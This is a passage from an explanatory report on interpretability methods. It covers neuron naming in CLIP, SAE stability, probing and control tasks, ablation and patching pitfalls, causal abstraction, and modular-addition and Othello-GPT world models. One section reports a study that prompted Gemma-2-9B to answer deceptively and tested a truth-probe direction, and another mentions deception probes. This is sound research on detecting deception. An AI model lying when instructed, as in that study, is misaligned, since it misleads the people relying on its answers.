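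Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in CLIP that responds to photographs of apples and names it "apple". The name suggests that the neuron tracks whether a picture contains an apple. But if it behaves like the Spider-Man neuron, it will also respond to a sheet of paper with "apple" written on it, and a more accurate name would be "something to do with apples, whether fruit or writing". Both names predict the same responses to ordinary photographs of fruit, so the researcher couldn't work out which is right from those photographs alone, however many they used.

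OpenAI attributes the errors to how *well* CLIP reads text, so the finance neuron isn't unreliable. It may be a robust signal of things to do with money but a brittle signal of piggy banks. Whether a pattern is brittle therefore depends on the property it is supposed to track, and sometimes the solution is to rename the pattern. CLIP also made fewer of these mistakes when people worded the candidate descriptions more carefully, so it probably still had information about the apple when it answered "iPod".

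### Small changes, new settings and unreliable tools

The definition of robust usefulness covers only the changes that researchers choose to allow, which are usually tiny. A paper label is a large, visible change. A signal could remain predictive under every tiny change and still fail when someone adds a label, uses a different camera or uses the model at another hospital.

Mouton and colleagues tested their medical classifiers on images with altered contrast, blur, compression and noise. On tissue slides, the accuracy of the normally trained classifier fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. The adversarially trained one started lower, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. Signals that tiny changes can reverse therefore tend to fail in new conditions too. On pneumonia X-rays, however, a classifier trained only on brittle signals still did well on the altered images. The alterations were also artificial,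 and the researchers did not test images from a new source. The same problem occurs in language models, where a probe that detects deception in one kind of conversation may fail in another.

Sometimes the tool researchers use to read a model is unstable even though the model is stable. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced a single word in a prompt with a synonym and compared the most active SAE latents before and after. The overlap fell by roughly 30%, but the individual latents they had selected stayed on or off as before. When they searched for the most disruptive replacement word instead of using a synonym, they could switch many individual latents too. Even after those changes, probes on the language model's own activations could still detect, for example, whether a prompt was harmful.

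This suggests that much of the instability came from the SAE. The evidence is incomplete, because each probe checked only one broad property. The model's activations may have changed in other ways that the SAE correctly picked up. Still, a list of a prompt's top latents is likely to change somewhat after a harmless rewording.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar problem with images. In one example, adding random noise directly to the SAE's encoding of a rose hip photograph switched on latents that had been weak or absent, but the classifier's top answer stayed the same. Noise that followed the structure of the data disturbed the latents much less.

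SAEs that learn different latents can still support the same finding. *SALVE* (2025) compared ten SAEs trained on the same image model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The SAEs learned different sets of latents, but using each one to suppress the model's classes one by one had nearly identical effects on accuracy, and the same classes were hardest to suppress. The finding about which classes resist suppression therefore doesn't depend on any one SAE, although the name given to a particular latent might.

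### Robust or brittle, used or unused

A model doesn't necessarily use the signal that holds up best. A signal is robust if it holds up when the input changes, and the model uses it if changing the signal changes the output. A signal can have both properties, only one, or neither.

| | The model uses it | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | Kidney anatomy, in a scan classifier that Mouton and colleagues trained adversarially | Ear shape, in a classifier that gives all its weight to the checkerboard |
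| **Brittle** | The invisible signals that Ilyas and colleagues' classifier learned from images with the wrong labels | The latents that noise switched on in the rose hip photograph without changing the top answer |

The kidney example relies on maps showing which pixels most affected the classifier's answer. After a small change to the scan, the maps for the adversarially trained classifier stayed on relevant anatomy, while those for the non-robust one shifted markedly and looked almost like noise. The rose hip example is weaker evidence, because a latent can influence a classifier without changing its top answer.

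Researchers who look for patterns they can name are likely to find robust signals first, since people can recognise ears but can't see a faint checkerboard. Ilyas and colleagues warned that as long as models rely on brittle signals, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If a classifier relied only on the checkerboard, ear shape might still be the easiest pattern to find and name inside it, even though erasing ear shape would not change the classifier's answers.

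## Information that can be read out and information the model uses

A probe could find ear shape in a classifier that relies only on the checkerboard, but it wouldn't show that the classifier ignores ear shape. To learn that, researchers have to change the pattern the probe found and see what happens to the classifier's answer. Both kinds of experiment are easy to misread. A probe can succeed because it learned the task itself, and an intervention can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

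### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether BERT's activations carry information about grammatical number. They collect sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, run the sentences through BERT and record the activation at each subject. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn an activation into a probability for each label, while keeping BERT's weights fixed. A linear probe computes this probability from the activation's strength along one direction.

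Training adjusts the probe to lower its cross-entropy loss. For each example, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so it is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 0.5 and about 3.3 bits for 0.1. The researchers then measure the average loss on sentences they kept out of the training set.

This average puts a floor under the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h, which is

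I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of the activation. Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each activation. But no probe can do better than the best possible use, so its expected loss is at least H(Z|h). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the loss exceeds H(Z|h) by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. Therefore

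I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the subjects are singular and half plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the test sentences and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the activation carries at least 0.53 bits about number (give or take some sampling error, since the test set is finite).

Suppose a second probe gets exactly the same sentences right but is more confident, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. Its loss is about 0.68 bits, so the floor drops to 0.32, even though BERT and the accuracy haven't changed. A low floor can result from a bad probe, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

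### An activation contains everything the sentence does

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most powerful probe they can train, because it gives the highest lower bound. They then show that this goal makes probing look rather odd. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about grammatical number as the sentence does. The same would be true of a network with random weights, provided it also gave different sentences different activations. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that probes also recover a lot from randomised models in practice.

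It is therefore unsurprising that BERT contains information about grammatical number. The success of a *simple* probe is more interesting because it shows that the information is easy to extract.

### Did the probe do the work itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible labels, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so "dog" might get label 17 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned anything about these random labels, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its label.

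Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is very slightly more accurate, but it can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo encodes parts of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy barely changed.

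Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Pimentel and colleagues object that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is no different from a probe extracting the answer. They prefer to measure how much more BERT's activations reveal than the word alone. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages, because most words have one likely part of speech whatever the context. Belinkov notes that later work found this comparison and selectivity to be almost equivalent as controls, in theory and in experiments. The objection also concerns how much information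 the activations contain, whereas selectivity was meant to help judge how accessible that information is.

A control task has to match the shortcuts a probe might use. Random labels for words are little help in testing a probe for a property of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to states recorded while a model reasons step by step. The probes predicted which of these states would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Copying earlier states produced the right answer more often, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

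Even a selective probe may be detecting a correlated property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that a probe for grammatical category may mostly detect which word is present, which also reveals the category. They suggest instead predicting the activation from many properties at once, then leaving one out and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If leaving out grammatical category makes no difference while word identity is still included, the category added nothing of its own to the prediction.

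This method also allows comparisons that ordinary probes don't. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so they don't show that the speaker matters more to the model's activations. But as Shen and colleagues say, their method is still observational, so it can't show what the model does with either property.

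Belinkov describes two experiments that show the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which some property was the same in every example and therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing the properties that were easiest to decode didn't always do the most damage. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, the model got better at subject–verb agreement. So models do use some decodable properties, but you can't tell which ones from probe accuracy.

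### Removing, swapping and adding

The two-neuron layer from the start of this report can illustrate the three common interventions. In that layer, "dogs" gave the activation (2, 1), "dog" gave (−0.4, −2.2), and the plural direction was (0.6, 0.8).

*Ablation* removes part of a model's computation, such as the activation's strength along the plural direction. If the model still produces the right verb, it didn't need that direction at that point.

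*Patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

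Researchers can also patch a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the strengths of two activations along it, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Patching plurality from "dogs" into "dog" means adding (2 − (−2)) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) to the "dog" activation, (−0.4, −2.2). The result is exactly the "dogs" activation, (2, 1), because the two activations had the same tense and differed only in number.

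*Steering* adds a fixed amount of a direction whatever the input. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to "dogs" gives (3.8, 3.4), with a plural strength of 5, which may be higher than any real noun produces. Steering is useful for finding out what a direction can make a model do, but less useful for finding out what it does at ordinary strengths.

### Harding's tests

If a model gets worse after an ablation, it may have needed the property the researchers removed, or something else they removed by accident. Harding tries to separate these possibilities by setting two conditions on the intervention.

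The first is that the information about the property must really go down. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. Let g be a probe, h the activation and a(h) the activation after the intervention. For every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the later layers read the property,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The first condition is that each of these probes must become less certain. Memorising probes don't count as plausible stand-ins, so selectivity is useful here too. The second condition is that probes for all *other* properties must make roughly the same predictions as before. If both conditions hold and the output gets worse by the task's own measure, the model was using the information.

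In "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". Researchers can test whether BERT uses information about number by removing it and checking whether this preference disappears. The first condition, that the ablation removes all information about number, prevents them from wrongly concluding that BERT doesn't use it. If BERT also stores number along a direction they missed, removing only the one they found might have no effect. The second condition, that the ablation leaves other information intact, prevents the opposite mistake. If the ablation also scrambled BERT's information about which words belong together, BERT might lose the preference for that reason.

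Nobody can check every probe or every other property, so Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the result with random interventions of the same size. The repeated erasure that Lasri and colleagues used on BERT is a fair approximation. It stops linear probes from finding the property, but a non-linear probe still might. It can also damage other properties whose directions overlap with the erased ones.

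The test for misrepresentation moves the probes towards the true label, such as "noun" for "waltzes", rather than making them less certain, and again leaves other properties alone. If the output improves, the original state was a misrepresentation. Patching from a similar sentence might move the probes the right way, but only if BERT represents the word correctly in that sentence, which the inputs alone can't guarantee.

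### Matching brackets

It is hard to list every property of natural language that a model might track. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) avoids this problem by using small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so a network has to find that opening bracket to predict the closing one.

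The researchers looked for three properties. *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. *Distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The *top of the stack* is the most recent unclosed bracket, which is the one needed to do the task. The basic task had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head, the part that copies information from earlier positions. They correctly matched 98.2–100% of brackets that were at least ten positions apart.

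All three properties were decodable, but not equally well. A probe for the top of the stack was 100% accurate, even on sequences longer or deeper than those in its training set. On ordinary sequences, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, and the distance probe's had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance. Both correlations fell to 0.18 on longer sequences. Even on ordinary sequences, the distance probe had larger squared errors than if it had always guessed the average. Depth is a better example of a decodable property than distance, especially in four harder versions of the task, where the probe explained 71–89% of the variance in depth.

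Ablating the depth direction did not lower accuracy on the harder versions. For distance, the researchers compared removing several directions at once with removing the same number of random directions from the 64-dimensional activation. Removing the two main distance directions had no measurable effect, while removing two random ones lowered accuracy by 0.197. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random ones. Removing 16 distance directions did more damage, lowering accuracy by 0.316, compared with 0.625 for 16 random ones.

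The researchers then masked a single attention link in the second layer, from the closing position to the matching opening bracket, which stopped the network from copying anything from that bracket. On the harder versions, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random link. The networks had been almost perfect before, so losing that one link destroyed nearly all of their ability to match distant brackets.

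Patching helped to locate the step where this happens. The researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong type, which made the network get the closing one wrong, then copied in activations from the original run at the closing position. Copying before the second layer's attention step fixed almost nothing, and copying after it fixed everything. The failure of the earlier patches is the informative result, because the later ones were guaranteed to work, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. After the last attention step, the network computes each position separately, so restoring the original state at the closing position must restore the original output there.

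However, an experiment in the appendix suggests that the networks do use the depth and distance they encode to find the right bracket. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier one, and copies most from the positions that match best. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.890 with 32. But they give no matching figure for random dimensions, and removing that many random directions from the activations was also very damaging.

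The two results are compatible because they concern different places in the network. The probes read the output of the final layer, and the main ablations removed directions from the same layer. By then, attention has found the bracket, so removing depth can only affect the last step, where the network turns its activation into a prediction. It is therefore more accurate to say that the last step doesn't need depth than that the network doesn't use it, since the earlier search for the matching bracket may well use depth.

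Results were similar for English sentences, where the network had to match a verb to its subject across up to three distracting nouns. Masking the link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the network did part of the matching in its first layer, and accuracy dropped sharply only when the researchers masked both links. One of the bracket networks had also learned to do the matching in its first layer, so even a task this simple has more than one solution.

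These networks are tiny, and their tasks suit a single sharp attention link because one earlier token determines the answer. A network trained on a task that combines several properties might make more use of the directions that probes find.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". A direction from earlier work on truth separated true statements from false ones well enough to rank a pair, one true and one false, correctly about 98% of the time.

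Removing this direction changed Gemma's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model did use it to some extent. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents then broke the activation into parts. One ranking ordered the latents by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and another by how much a small change in each latent's strength would affect Gemma's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists had only 12 latents in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

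Ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of Gemma's answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random latents. The gap between shared and probe-only latents was smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, ablating the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only latents changed 8.5%.

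Alignment is a poor guide partly because it doesn't measure how strongly a latent is active. A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its strength multiplied by its alignment, so a perfectly aligned latent that is always at zero contributes nothing. The probe became useful for finding latents that affect the answer when the researchers also took strength into account. Sixteen latents chosen this way were enough to change 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned.

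The changes also show why "truth" would be a risky name for these latents. Answers changed on 90 of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Gemma's factual accuracy under the instruction to deceive fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to push the model towards answering "True", which isn't the same as making it honest. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

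### The right answer, unused

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer while the right one is still easy to read from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) told models that KEY1 was "apple", added filler text, told them that KEY2 was "banana", added more filler, and asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time in the probing experiment and often answered with one of the other candidate words.

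The researchers then trained a linear probe on those errors alone. From the final layer, it recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 candidates. With twice as much filler, its accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder version, where the same key had three values and the question was about the first, the corresponding figures were 35% and 12%.

They call the information that the model's final state H carries about the correct value V, I(V;H), *available*, and the information that its answer Y carries about V, I(V;Y), *used*. The model computes its answer from its final state, so the used information can never exceed the available information, and the ratio of used to available is the fraction that reaches the answer. The argument about BERT's activations already implies that plenty of information should be available. The probe also shows that this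 information was available in a simple form, one step before the output.

"Used" here means that the information reaches the answer, which is stricter than having some influence. The representation of "apple" might have influenced the model even if the model gave more weight to "banana" because it came later. Patching gives some evidence of such a conflict, since late attention layers tended to restore the right answer and the later non-attention parts tended to undo it. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model was capable of the task. The main tests used artificial text, so this explanation may not apply to mistakes about real documents.

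### Backup pathways and unnatural activations

An ablation can fail to affect the output even though the model normally depends on what it removed. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on language models with backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate another component. Interventions at early layers are especially likely to lose their effect this way, because many later steps can compensate. Harding suggests checking how the prediction changes after each later layer, as well as at the end.

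The opposite problem arises when an intervention produces an activation that the model never would. The later layers may then behave in strange ways that reveal little about how they normally work. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum carries this risk, as does setting a direction to zero if zero is not a value it usually takes. Joshi and colleagues also note that researchers sometimes find an accurate probe direction that doesn't reliably change behaviour when used for steering.

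### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction can activate a pathway that is dormant in both of the runs involved, even though patching seems safer because it uses values from real runs.

Another layer could have two neurons. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the next layer ignores it. The second is always 0 on these sentences, but if it rose to 1, the model would write a plural verb. A plural sentence therefore gives (1, 0) and a singular one gives (−1, 0). Copying the whole plural activation into the singular run changes only the first neuron, which the next layer ignores, so the verb stays singular.

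Now patch along a direction halfway between the two neurons, v = (0.71, 0.71). The plural activation has a strength of 0.71 along it and the singular one −0.71, a difference of about 1.41. The patched activation is

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The second neuron is now at 1, and the verb becomes plural as expected. But the direction only appears to represent number. It predicts number because it includes the first neuron, which has no effect on the verb, and patching it changes the verb because it also includes the second neuron, which is not correlated with number.

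Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in a middle part of the network reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching that entire part increased it by 8%. This comparison is a useful check for any patched direction, since part of an activation shouldn't normally have a much larger effect than the whole. Checking only that the patch is small enough to look natural doesn't help. In the two-neuron example, the change has a length of 1.41, while the two real activations are 2 apart.

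According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues disputed in 2024 that this is an illusion, replying that such effects can still be meaningful. Their position is easier to understand if the same layer is described by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) instead of by its two neurons. Both directions track number and influence the verb, but their effects on the verb are opposite and cancel out. The algebra fits either description. Makelov and colleagues concede this but find it implausible that so many layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs.

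The choice between the two descriptions matters less for deciding what the layer represents. On either description, the layer's information about number doesn't affect the verb in an ordinary run, so the patch alone doesn't establish a representation in the sense used here. Direction-patching can still be useful. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found another direction in the residual stream and confirmed its role with separate experiments on the components that write to it and read from it.

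### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "find the subject, store its number, choose the verb to match", and not just whether one direction matters. *Causal abstraction* makes this question precise. Researchers choose which part of the activation corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. They then set a variable to the value it has for another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the algorithm's output with the network's. If the outputs match after every such swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match.

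Most of this work uses linear maps, which means looking for variables along directions. But the definition also allows nonlinear maps, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then do the computing that researchers hoped to find in the network, by identifying the input from the activation, working out the value of every variable in the algorithm, and putting each value where the test expects it.

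In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to get 100% agreement on the task of completing sentences with the right name, even though the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The models were from the Pythia family, and with more training, simpler maps were enough. So a match can still be evidence that the network has learned something, depending on how simple the map is.

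Restricting the map to linear functions would avoid the problem, but it would miss anything the network stores in another form, such as the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A reasonable minimum is to run the same search on an untrained network, much like running the same probe on random labels in a control task. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network shows very little.

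### What each result supports

Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks into three kinds: what occurs together, what happens on average when you change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind doesn't by itself support the next. For example, an ablation that reduces refusals by 20% across a set of prompts doesn't show why the model refused a particular one.

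| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the property on new inputs | The property is decodable from this layer | Whether the probe did the work, and whether the model uses the property |
| The probe also has high selectivity | Memorising the control labels is harder for the probe than the real task | Whether it reads a correlated property, and whether the model uses either one |
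| Removing the property makes the output worse, while random removals don't and other properties survive | Later steps use information about the property on this task | Whether the model uses it on other tasks |
| Removing the property changes nothing | The output doesn't depend on it at this point in the network | Whether a backup took over, another copy remained, or an earlier step had already used it |
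| Patching one direction changes the output as expected | Changing this direction can change the behaviour | Whether the patch woke a dormant pathway, which patching the whole component can help to reveal |
| Steering produces the behaviour | A strong enough push along the direction can cause it | What the direction does at ordinary strengths |
| The network and an algorithm agree after swaps, using a simple map that fails on an untrained network | The network behaves like the algorithm on the tested swaps | Whether another algorithm fits equally well |

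## Structured representations: when the arrangement inside mirrors the arrangement outside

A network's activations can work somewhat like a map, if relations among them match relations among the things they represent and the model uses the match. On a map of Toronto, the distances and angles between marks match those between places in the city, so you can use it to work out a route that nobody has drawn. A direction that encodes whether a noun is plural carries far less information, because it represents only one fact about one noun.

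A match counts only if the model uses it, because a match alone is easy to find. You could assign the numbers 0 to 112 to any 113 different activations and call three activations "related" whenever the first two numbers add up to the third. This relation would mirror addition perfectly, but nothing in the network need depend on it. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem when they proved that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm.

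### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough to analyze almost completely. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but with just one layer. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

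It does this by placing the numbers around a circle. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a slide rule, which lays numbers out along a line. On a line, 100 + 50 would go past the end, but on a circle it wraps round to 37. If 113 is a full turn, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/113, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These add up to 477.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9°, which is the angle for 37.

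The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

which for 100 and 50 gives

0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354 ≈ −0.47

and this is the cosine of 117.9°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer, 37, has no gap and scores 1.

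With a single circle, 38 would score 0.998, almost the same as 37's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 moves a number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far around these as it would around the single circle. If the five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They found that the weights from the neurons to the output mostly used just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93–98% of the variation in the activation's strength along each direction.

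Their ablations showed that the network depends on these directions. When they kept only the ten directions, the network's loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

So adding numbers corresponds to adding angles, and the network gets its answers from the angles. The circle also explains how the network can add pairs it never saw in training, which it couldn't do if it had only learned a separate pattern for each pair. But networks don't always learn the same circuit for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms.

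### A board the model never saw

Othello-GPT has a more complicated world to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but to know the colours you have to follow every capture.

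Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT only on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. Small neural networks did far better as probes, with an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

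The model's representation of the board turned out to be linear after all, with discs labelled "mine" or "yours" as described earlier. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) defined "mine" as the colour of the player about to move. Its linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common state for that square and move number. This encoding suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, not on which are black or white.

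It also explains why linear probes for black and white failed. If "mine" and black's turn each count as +1, and "yours" and white's turn each count as −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the two numbers gives the sign of their product.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the *edited* board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

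Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding vectors to the activations. The average number of errors was 0.10 after adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to change a disc's owner, and 0.02 after adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc.

These edits are good evidence of structure because changing one disc changes which moves are legal on other squares, along the lines that run through it. The later layers can only get those moves right by combining the edited square with its neighbours in a way that matches the real board. Memorisation is an especially poor explanation for the results on impossible boards, since the model can't have been trained on what follows them. Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which affected a given prediction. In almost all cases, the squares that made the move legal had the largest effect.

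The model's use of the squares together makes this a representation of a board, so the vectors themselves don't have to look like one. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' vectors for neighbouring squares, the trained network gave a rough grid, but the untrained network also gave a grid, though a jumbled one.

### One board or many local rules

Even if Othello-GPT represents the board internally, it may work out the board's state in a messy way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research post, argues that the model uses many separate rules, each limited to a small part of the board. In one of the post's examples, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong about B4 or C4, and later layers have to correct it.

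The researchers also found 610 neurons that each responded almost perfectly to a set of local patterns that make one move legal. Removing such neurons in layers 3–6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5% on average, so each contributes a little. They called their work an interim report and said they could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm.

Commenters on the post gave two reasons why local rules might be compatible with such an algorithm, or at least hard to avoid. A short program that loops over the board runs as a long series of local checks, and if a computer performed them all at once, they would look like many unrelated rules. A transformer also can't just update the finished board from the previous move, because it finishes that board in too late a layer to use it in calculating the next one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work through as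 many as 60 moves, so rough rules with later corrections may be close to the best it can do.

I think the local rules are stronger evidence against the claim that the model uses a neat procedure than against the claim that it represents the board. The example rule changes the same "mine" and "yours" states that the probes read and the edits rely on.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which is hard for the single-board account to explain. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so shortcuts may be enough to find the moves. But edits to the model's internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts.

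### Does the board help with a new task?

If a model has learned the world behind its data, we might expect it to use that knowledge when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by studying models' inductive bias, the way a learner generalises beyond its examples.

Researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 move lists labelled by their resulting boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at the model's predictions for other move lists. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that generalises from the board should give all of them the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.708. For giving different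 boards different labels, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843, so training on Othello seemed to make the model worse at this.

The models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues retrained another kind of network to output the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. As they put it, the model recovered "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

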